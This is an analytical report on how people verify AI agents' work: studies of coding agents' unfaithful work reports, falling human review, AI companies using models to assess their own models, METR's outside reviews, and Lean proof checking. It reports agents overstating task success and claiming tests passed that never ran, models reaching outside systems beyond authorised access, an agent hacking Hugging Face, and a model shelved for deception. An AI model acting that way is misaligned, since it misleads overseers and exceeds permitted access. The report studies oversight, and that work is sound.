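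About 90% of the episodes made extra work for developers and reduced their trust but did no damage to their systems. Tang and colleagues warn that this does not show agents are safe, because the developers were there to catch problems before they spread. Agents corrected themselves unprompted in only 3% of the 1,504 episodes with a visible resolution. That figure is bound to understate how often agents catch their own mistakes, because an agent that corrected itself before the developer objected would not appear in the data.

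### A growing share of a falling total

Between February 2025 and April 2026, episodes per developer message fell, but the share involving false reports grew. False reports may still have become less common per message. For example, if episodes fell from 12 to 6 per 100 messages while the share involving false reports rose from 20% to 26%, episodes with false reports would fall from 2.4 to about 1.6 per 100 messages.

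Part of the growing share of episodes with false reports may come from a change in tools. Developers who use an agent inside a code editor tend to work closely with it, while those who run it from the command line usually hand over broader tasks. False reports appeared in 20% of episodes in editors and 27% on the command line, and the command-line sessions were concentrated in the later months. When Tang and colleagues analysed the two groups separately, the share rose in both, but neither rise was statistically significant. The change in tools could also explain some of the fall in the overall rate of episodes, since they were less than half as frequent per message on the command line.

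Tang and colleagues suspect that training is partly to blame for the growing share, but their logs can't test this.

### False claims that nobody challenged

Developers can object only to faults they notice. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* compares the claims in one report from each of 435 randomly sampled sessions with the log of what the agent had done up to that point. In 162 reports (37.24%), at least one claim was false or went further than the log could support, and 100 of these reports contained two or more such claims.

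The rate is lower than in OverclaimBench, where agents were misleading in just over half of all reviews, but Smyth and colleagues designed those tasks to be demanding.

Tang and colleagues' 22.58% is a share of the episodes in which developers objected to something, so it would fall if agents broke more instructions, even if their reports were just as accurate. The 37.24% is a share of reports, and it includes false claims that no developer noticed. Neither figure is the chance that a particular claim is false, but the accuracy figures for the researchers' automated detector imply that about a fifth of the roughly 2,400 claims in its test were unfaithful.

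Developers seem to have let many of these claims pass. The researchers used SWE-chat, a collection of about 5,800 sessions that is also part of Tang and colleagues' data, and started from 1,221 false reports that Tang's team had identified. Even if each of those came from a different session, developers visibly objected to a false report in at most 21% of sessions. Yet 37% of the sampled sessions contained an unfaithful report, even though the researchers checked only one report per session. This comparison is rough because some of the claims may have been true but unsupported, giving developers no reason to object. The researchers also caution that their sample doesn't provide an estimate for the whole collection.

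### Tests that passed and work that never arrived

To classify false claims, the researchers used cases where a developer had challenged a claim and the agent had admitted that it was wrong or unsupported, since these left less room for dispute. The 339 claims fell into four categories, and a few belonged to more than one.

| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | The agent reported "Done", but the changes had not reached the place where the developer needed them |
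| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 pending tasks when there were 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent claimed that a program prints no completion message in trial runs, but the developer had output showing one |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent reported that a repair was running and healthy, but the health check had tested the previous version |

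In the first example, the agent had to update an existing pull request, which is a proposal to merge a set of changes into a project. The agent merged the changes, ran 225 tests, all of which passed, and sent the result to the project's main repository. But the pull request was linked to a contributor's separate copy of the project, so the pull request didn't change.

The developer noticed because the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent sent the work again under the expected name, which had no effect. It then discovered that it had been using the wrong repository, sent the changes to the contributor's copy, and confirmed that the pull request was ready to merge. The developer could not have found this fault in the test results, because the tests didn't check where the changes were sent.

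Dealing with a false claim took an average of 4.3 further messages from the developer and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent time. The median time was 5.57 minutes, and one case in ten took more than 32 minutes. These times exclude periods when the agent was waiting for the developer, so they don't measure how long the developer spent reading and testing. Developers expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these cases, compared with 18% in other sessions. The figures cover only false claims that somebody challenged in the conversation. A false claim discovered after a release would probably take much more time and effort to deal with.

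### What a short report leaves out

An overseer may learn little about how an agent worked from its report, even if the report is accurate. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared agents' final reports with their action records in SWE-chat. The median session contained 59 actions, and the median report contained four claims. On average, a report mentioned about one action in eleven. An AI model given only the report could reconstruct about a fifth of the record, even though it had to name only the types of action.

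Some of this brevity is unavoidable, since a report of every action would be as long as the record. But reports were almost equally incomplete whether or not the developer later had to change the agent's code, so an overseer can't spot a bad session by how much the report leaves out.

Reports also tended to resemble the agent's original plan more closely when the agent had departed from it. This could mislead an overseer who had approved the plan, because she would recognise the steps and have less reason to check further. The measure is coarse, though, because it compares only the order of broad types of action, and most reports contain few claims.

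In one session, an agent reported "All tests pass" when it had searched the test files but never run them. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tried to count such cases with an AI judge. They checked 99 of its verdicts by hand and found that it accepted agents' claims far too readily, so they drew no conclusion from the count.

All three sets of findings wholly or partly use data from SWE-chat, so they don't independently confirm one another. The developers in that collection chose to have their sessions logged and worked on public projects, and about 83% of the sessions used Claude Code. Private company projects may have stricter review or tighter deadlines.

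### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

Usage data can also show how people supervise an agent while it works. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve, which lets the agent act without asking permission for each step, in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops, and the median turn takes about 45 seconds. The longest turns are growing, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

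In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. By June, almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets certain commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval.

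A 97% approval rate is consistent with careful review, because a perfectly attentive user would approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. The better test is whether people reject the harmful ones, and in Anthropic's trial, paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands. Rejecting a plan isn't always a sign of vigilance, because the user may prefer another approach. Still, plans are probably easier to judge than single commands, because a plan covers the whole job, arrives before the work starts and concerns what the user wants.

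Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in which an automated classifier reviewed the agent's actions. Anthropic didn't assign users to the two methods at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Willison agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make them safe, but notes that the classifier also misses some dangerous commands.

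### Whether oversight is fading or changing form

Anthropic interprets the usage data as showing a change in how people oversee agents. New users approve each step in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and requiring people to approve every action would slow them down without necessarily making them safer.

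The same data could also mean that people are checking less. A user who sees approval prompts can stop a bad step by refusing it, but a user on auto-approve has to interrupt the agent. Interruptions could therefore rise while people stop fewer steps overall. Suppose a turn contains five prompts and the user has a 3% chance of rejecting each one. She then rejects at least one prompt in 14% of turns. If she switches to auto-approve and her interruptions rise from 5% to 9% of turns, the increase doesn't make up for the lost refusals.

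Many interruptions also have little to do with catching mistakes. In Anthropic's sample, users corrected the agent or gave it missing technical information in 32% of interruptions. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

People seem to be less involved in agents' work when the tasks are more complex. On Anthropic's public API, people were involved in some way in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Both figures are probably too high, because the AI that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when a task has many steps. That is a good reason to use another method, but it isn't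 evidence that people have found another way to check the work.

Intervening less can be sensible when an agent improves. Among Anthropic staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. But people who check less may not notice if the agent later gets worse, as in the earlier example of the shop's programmer.

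Anthropic could help decide between the two readings by searching old sessions for mistaken or harmful steps and counting how many of them users stopped. Oversight would have changed form if experienced users stopped as large a share as new users did, and weakened if they stopped a much smaller share on tasks of similar difficulty.

### What developers say about their own checks

Surveys can cover habits that logs don't record. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. About half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code agents wrote. But 61% of these careful reviewers often approved at least one type of action, such as accessing the internet or running a destructive command, without looking at it closely. So did 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

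Reviewing code can't replace reviewing an agent's actions, because an agent can delete data or read a file of passwords without leaving any sign of it in the finished code. Yet only 20% of the developers logged or audited what their agents did.

Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who gave agents more freedom compensated with other precautions, as they might if oversight were only changing form. These developers tended to approve actions without close review more often, and they were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricting the agent's access. The survey didn't test whether they watched the agent more closely instead. Overall, 57% of developers said they watched its output and stepped in when necessary.

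Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long developers had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more actions.

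In the same survey, 69% of the developers agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the amount of code that agents produce. Half said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long, and 41% said they often saw agents claim to have finished when parts of the work were missing or broken.

Developers' accounts support both readings of Anthropic's data. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. In the survey, 69% interrupted or redirected agents during the work, 52% checked the result at the end and 51% set limits in advance. But 40% let agents run with little active monitoring, and about a third had become less careful about permission requests over time. Respondents could choose several answers, so the same person may set strict limits on one project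 and leave the agent alone on another.

The interviews help explain the change. One person stopped paying attention once the requests became familiar. Another had the skill and authority to check the code but not the time. With three hours to deliver a piece of work, this developer said, "I'm not going to read anything", and would test the result and ship it if it worked.

Some developers use software for part of the checking. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 39% used another tool or agent to check an agent's work, while 74% reviewed the changes manually. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 12% relied on another AI tool to review code. The questions differ too much to reveal a trend, and neither figure shows whether the second system misses the same errors as the first.

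### Failures that people don't remember

People may report better habits than they have. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 70% said they paid close attention to permissions. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's trial, though the trial had different participants.

Surveys also depend on what users remember. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) listed 23 kinds of failure described in Reddit posts, then asked 73 experienced users to recall a time when an agent had let them down. Only about half described a specific failure relevant to the study, and their answers covered 14 of the 23 kinds. When the researchers showed them concrete examples, each kind turned out to have happened to at least one person. Thirteen of the 16 people asked about excessive flattery or apology had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted.

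An open question about what goes wrong will therefore miss a lot. Giving examples can help people remember failures, but not ones they never noticed. Mittal and colleagues found that people rated the more serious kinds of failure, including agents reporting actions they never took, as harder to notice. If those ratings are right, surveys will undercount some of the worst failures. Only 14 to 17 people rated each kind, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the result for any single kind.

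It is also getting harder to know who is answering surveys. Wu and colleagues received 583 submissions and kept 203. They rejected 251 because respondents finished suspiciously fast, and five because respondents identified themselves as bots or language models. One rejected answer began "A strong survey response would be:", which looks like text copied from a chatbot.

### Little evidence from outside software

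Almost all of these logs and surveys concern programming, but software engineering accounted for just under 50% of the actions that agents took through Anthropic's public API. The rest were spread across fields such as customer service, sales and finance, none of which made up more than a few percent. Software engineering's share of separate tasks could be smaller, because a programming task involves many actions, each counted separately.

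Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich wanted to repeat their comparison outside programming but couldn't find suitable data. One collection they considered recorded each action's type and screen position but nothing the agent wrote, so it had no reports to check.

Results from software may not carry over to fields such as law, medicine or finance, where checking an agent's work often takes more effort. Anthropic expects that this could slow the growth of trust, which would lead people to delegate less. But a manager who can't practically check a contract or a set of accounts might accept the agent's report sooner than a programmer would, and the logs would contain no complaint about a mistake until someone discovered it.

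## Case study: AI companies that use AI to build and assess AI

AI companies hand much of their own work to agents, including part of the job of judging whether their models are safe. A missed fault can do wider harm there than at an online shop, because it can end up in a model that thousands of other firms use. Anthropic is the best-documented example, because it publishes figures on its use of Claude, has filed papers with US regulators ahead of a public share sale, and has let METR examine internal data. Claude writes most of the company's code, helps to catch faults in it, rates its own share of the research, and comments on the company's risk assessment.

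### Most of the code and some of the reviewing

Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), which draws on a securities filing. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. Investors can sue over false statements in a US share registration, so Anthropic had good reason to get these numbers right.

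But these figures measure the volume of code, and research speeds up by less than that. Suppose a researcher spends half her week on code and half on choosing questions and interpreting results, and every project needs both. If an agent makes the coding instant, she can finish twice as many projects, not 45 times as many. The rest of the extra code must go into bigger projects or into experiments she wouldn't have bothered with before. Thomas Kwa of METR considers this kind of bottleneck in a post that estimates Anthropic's research speed from its code output. He notes that others at METR disagree with him, and that Claude checked his maths but no other person did.

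In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported an eightfold rise in output per engineer. According to the website Tokenfeed, the company said this almost certainly overstated the real gain. A survey of 130 employees suggested a fourfold gain, and Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

But the volume of code matters a great deal for review. An engineer who contributed 100 lines a day in 2024 would contribute 4,500 at the new rate. She would need more than 11 hours to read each day's code at 400 lines an hour, the reading speed assumed for the Bun port.

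People at Anthropic still review code. Tokenfeed reports that an automated Claude reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the problems that human reviewers missed. This is a good reason to add Claude to human review, but not to replace the human reviewers, because it doesn't show how many problems Claude would have missed that they caught.

### Claude's rating of its own share of the research

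In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models.

Such a rating is a self-report even if one copy of Claude did the work and another rated it. Both copies may share a bias toward giving the agent too much credit, or too little, so a second rating from Claude can't settle doubts about the 26%. A person would have to check the records to work out who proposed an experiment, who changed its direction and who decided what the results meant.

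The error could be large. If Claude actually led 15% of the work, a rater that recognised 95% of those cases, and wrongly credited Claude with 14% of the work that people led, would report 26%. If Claude led 35%, a rater that recognised three quarters of those cases and never wrongly credited Claude would also report 26%.

The February figure makes the first of these errors less likely. A rater that habitually credited Claude with 14% of other people's work would have reported about 14% in February, when Claude led almost nothing. Most of the rise is probably real if Anthropic used the same model and instructions both times, though a different rater or different kinds of work could have led to different errors. Anthropic could check by having people rate 250 randomly chosen pieces of work without seeing Claude's answers, which would estimate the share of work Claude led to within about five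 percentage points.

The company also has evidence that doesn't come from Claude, such as staff surveys, but each kind has its own weakness. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and held 53 long interviews. When Anthropic used a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) judged the results to be little evidence about the level of risk because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's earlier research had also shown that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get.

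Tests with known answers avoid both kinds of opinion, but models are becoming too capable for them. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5 in June, METR (2026) tested the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on its abilities. On a more open-ended research task, Mythos 5 made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on. That weakness would matter if a model were leading research, and would matter more if it were assessing research.

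### The incident that an agent's search missed

Anthropic also uses Claude to look for misconduct by Claude. In July 2026 it disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up gave them access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had relied on an agentic search to find the relevant records so that it could disclose quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts. Staff came across them in August while assembling material for METR, and found a fourth incident.

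Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. A person spending one minute on each would have needed over 150,000 hours, or about 77 working years. The second search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

Finding the four known incidents is a useful but small test of the search. A search that catches only half of all incidents would still find all four one time in sixteen. The staff who designed the search also knew what those four looked like, so it may do worse on an unfamiliar kind. An outsider's request for the records exposed the gap the first time, because it gave somebody a reason to go through them again.

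### A public figure and a private one

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is the company's own account of how dangerous its models are. In one section, Claude reviews the report's misalignment assessment. Claude may well find mistakes, and a person can check each one. Its approval is much less useful, because the assessment is about how far people can trust models like Claude.

Anthropic's report includes several disclosures that a company that only wanted to look safe would have left out. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It kept its estimate of the risk from automated research at "low" but with less confidence, partly because its best tests no longer distinguish between strong models. It also disclosed that it had failed for eleven months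 to notice a gap in a safety classifier. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists another disclosure, about unmonitored and unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources.

Anthropic's public version was more definite about research speed than its private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. It thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR calculated that one of the private indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

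Both descriptions are literally consistent with 1.97. The choice between them mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, and people outside the company could see only whether it had placed itself above or below that threshold.

### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR published three reviews of Anthropic in October and November 2026, on quite different terms.

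| Subject | Evidence METR had | Anthropic's rights over the text | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment (October) | The internal version of the risk report | Could veto or redact; did neither | Risk probably low, but the report is far from adequate to rule out misalignment |
| Risk from automated research (November) | The private report and extensive internal data | Could redact non-public information | Risk low, but the models had plausibly crossed the warning threshold |
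| Speed of progress (November) | Eleven weeks of internal data and about 15 staff interviews | Could redact non-public information, and removed most of the key evidence | Progress about twice as fast as before |

The October review was the lightest. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked from the company's report alone. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models had indeed been low in July, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and its training of the models to behave well.

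They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. Examples withheld from the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A verdict of "low" means little if the same methods would have produced it even when the risk was high. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the risk is high. If the company's methods would detect a high risk nine times in ten, a report of low risk cuts that chance to about 1%. If they would detect it only three times in ten, the chance falls to about 7%.

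A reassurance based on limited ability also stops holding as ability grows, and METR's other work that autumn examined how fast ability is growing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on work at the company by the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff from August to October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) explains the main calculation, which uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

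Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, it got 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, which would mean that without AI's help progress would be only about 1.2 times as fast as before. It also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model.

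Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measures and estimates of progress in algorithms. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that could help rival developers move faster. That is a sensible reason, since a rival might well learn something from the figures. METR is a much better source on this question than Anthropic, but the public still has to trust its account of records they haven't seen.

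Six weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra (2026) had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that if evaluators publish only a verdict, nobody can tell good evaluators from friendly ones. Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, also thinks that companies' safety claims are currently too vague for anyone to verify or disprove, and that outsiders therefore need raw evidence more than audits.

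### How independent METR is

The Gujarat audits went wrong because plants chose and paid their own auditors. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, but it accepted free use of the company's models, which it used mostly to analyse the data. So Claude probably did some of the work even in the outside review.

METR depends on the company for access. Partway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

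Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has too few staff, they have social ties to people at AI companies and share a research centre with some of them, and Anthropic can withdraw any authority they have. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but the comparison fails on authority because a bank can't ask its supervisor to leave.

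Gyges is right about authority but probably underrates what METR can do without it. Unlike auditors in Gujarat who depended on plants for their next job, METR has reported findings unfavorable to the company it reviewed. After reviewing the February report, METR wrote that it would likely have disagreed with the conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

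Anthropic has since changed its position somewhat. In October it began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team, and Anthropic has no veto over METR's publication of its risk analysis (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*). On 10 November, five days after METR's reviews, the company stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models", and so did not accept that its existing models had already crossed the threshold.

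### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Competition does not always beat caution, as OpenAI showed when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra instead of releasing it in October. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), quotes the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

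X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of Astra's development in early August, after internal tests showed significant progress in coding and cybersecurity. X-Risk Daily also reports that later that month the company said it would slow the development of its models while it overhauled its research and training systems. One of its agents had hacked Hugging Face, and its managers had not expected it.

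The shelved release is good evidence that AI companies still test their products and don't ignore the results. OpenAI tested its own model, got an unwelcome result and gave up a launch, though it is less clear how much it lost, because GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November. The case shows only that the tests catch some faults. A model that deceived more skilfully might have passed them, and OpenAI would then have had no problem to announce. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that METR has also found weaknesses in how the company monitors its internal agents.

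Much less is public about Google DeepMind. The forecasting company FutureSearch notes that the model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists the thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research as "not reached". But Google took part, with Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no control over the report's text. METR wrote that, except where it noted otherwise, nothing redacted had been important to its conclusions. So companies can sometimes let an evaluator publish most of what matters, at least when the evidence doesn't reveal how fast they are improving their models.

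### What pushes the companies each way

AI companies face enormous commercial pressure not to pause. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Fortune, 2026) puts the company's revenue for that quarter at $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and its future spending commitments at about $895 billion. Those commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, so Anthropic must grow much more to meet them comfortably. Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that revenue also pays for computing power, which leads to better models. A company that pauses to verify its work therefore gives up some revenue, along with some of the computing power and model improvements that revenue would have funded.

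*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints an exchange between Amodei and a critic, Nathan Calvin, that also includes a principled argument for staying at the frontier. Calvin's complaints include the 26% figure, heavy internal spending on faster AI research, and a revised safety policy that dropped Anthropic's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Amodei replied that a company is far more effective at raising industry standards if it is at the frontier. He defended the revised policy as necessary for flexibility, accepted that Anthropic had made some mistakes, and listed steps that had cost it money, such as strict safeguards against biological weapons.

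Those costs seem real, and they are evidence that not everything Anthropic does is salesmanship. But if a company's influence on safety depends heavily on being at the frontier, then any check slow enough to make the company lose its lead can look like a loss for safety, however useful the check would have been.

Reputation, liability and staff pressure give companies reasons to be cautious. An agent that breaks into another company's systems brings bad publicity and the risk of a lawsuit, and Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their training after the summer's incidents. In July, more than 1,100 AI company employees signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to back an international effort to pace automated AI development. But staff may not consistently push for caution, because, as Cotra points out, they stand to gain far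 more from going faster than outside scientists do.

These pressures work best on failures that people outside the companies can see. Hugging Face was certain to want to know who had hacked it. But outsiders are in no position to complain if Claude's share of research is really 15%, or if a monitoring system misses a third of what it should catch. That may be why the companies have responded quickly to incidents and more slowly to doubts about their measurements.

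Anthropic doesn't think one company can resolve this alone. According to The Decoder, it wants the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", and it wants others to be able to verify any pause. Each company would then need to know what its rivals' agents were doing, although it has trouble establishing what its own agents are doing.

### How much applies to ordinary firms

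AI companies are a bad guide for most managers in one respect, because they delegate under far more pressure than most managers will ever feel. Few firms are growing as fast as Anthropic or competing with rivals who may build a decisive advantage within a year. An accountancy practice that takes an extra month to check its agents' work will probably lose some clients, but it won't fall a generation behind.

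AI companies also have far better means of checking their agents' work than most organizations do. Anthropic can read its models' logs, retrain them when it finds a fault, and consult hundreds of people who understand how they fail. Most of its work is software, which programs can test. Yet Anthropic still needed an outsider's request to discover an incident it had missed, so a hospital or an insurer with a small technical staff shouldn't expect its agents to report their own incidents.

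An ordinary firm has one advantage. It can have one developer's model review the work of another's, and it has no stake in either looking good. But most of what it knows about the models' reliability comes from what their developers publish. A firm that accepts an agent's work because the system card reports few false claims is relying on the developer's tests, which another copy of the same model may have graded.

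## Ways to verify work without the agent's word

A firm that doesn't want to rely on a developer's tests can check its agents' work in at least four ways. It can ask for a proof that a small program can check, compare an agent's report with a record of its actions, have another AI examine those actions, or inspect a random sample of the finished work.

### Proofs that a computer checks

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an internal model, reporting progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. According to 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), OpenAI also revised 14 others to repair proofs, correct statements and clarify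 assumptions.

About 45% of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a programming language for writing theorems and proofs. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, points out that the three manuscripts OpenAI withdrew came with no Lean code.

Every step of a Lean proof is written as code, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the rules of logic and earlier results. Lecture notes from MIT describe the kernel as the only part anyone has to trust, and everything else, including code written by AI, as "untrusted search". Similarly, anyone can check the rows, columns and boxes of a completed sudoku without knowing who solved it or how. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) presents Lean as an answer to a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, where no researcher can personally verify every result.

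Lean's kernel rejects a proof if a sign error makes a step invalid. This check is a much better reason to trust Lean than the three withdrawals, which are only weak evidence because they all came from one mistake. If a single mistake occurred in a randomly chosen manuscript, there would be a 55% chance that the manuscript had no Lean code.

A reader still has to run the right checks. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, puts unreviewed AI proofs in the same category as deliberate attempts to mislead. A proof can contain "sorry", which marks a step nobody has proved, much like the empty stand-ins agents left in Bun. The ticks Lean shows beside a theorem don't rule out a "sorry" in the results the theorem relies on, so the reader should also have Lean list every assumption behind it.

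In the strictest check, a person writes the theorem in a separate file. A tool then builds the submitted proof in isolation, checks it with Lean's kernel, an independent checker, or both, and confirms that it proves exactly the theorem in the file. A second checker is useful because kernels can have bugs. skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* reports that Lean's developers fixed a bug in July 2026 that had let the kernel accept a false "disproof" of a famous conjecture.

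The check can also take more computing power than an outsider has. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 13 million lines. According to the Xena post, its writer ran out of memory trying to check the proof and declined to vouch for it until Anthropic provided access to a 96-core machine.

### Whether the theorem is the right one

Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what people think it means. Xena gives two lines of Lean that look like Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement in the code is false. An AI could disprove it in one line, but that wouldn't disprove Fermat's theorem.

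A similar slip occurred in August 2026. *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures* (2026), which discusses AI work on conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences, includes a disproof that relied on zero, although the original conjecture covered only positive numbers. It fully disproved the formal statement but left the original conjecture open. The AI-written summary included a warning about this, but readers can't count on getting one.

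Sometimes the code covers only part of a paper. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary. OpenAI never suggested otherwise. Similarly, in December 2026 OpenAI posted a Lean proof that there is a space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. Lean accepted the proof, and one such space is enough to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) notes that the six accompanying papers go further, for example by arguing that infinitely many such spaces exist.

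Confirming the statement can take a lot of work. The company Axiom has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups. The file that states the theorem depends on over 250,000 lines of code, including about 5,600 lines of definitions that give the theorem its meaning. At the 400 lines an hour assumed for the Bun port, a person would need about 14 hours to read the definitions and over 625 to read everything, though dense mathematics would take longer.

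The Xena post says its writer had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, a set of exceptional cases. It describes Axiom's proof of the statement as by far the strongest evidence that the statement is correct. That is reasonable, since many mistakes would make a theorem false and so impossible to prove. But a mistake can also make a theorem easier to prove, and then the proof would not show that the statement is correct.

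Programmers can use the same method. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes translating cryptographic code from Rust into Lean, where AI systems prove that it meets a mathematical specification. Lean's kernel checks every proof, so the AI can't get a false one accepted. The overseer still has to trust the translation and the specification.

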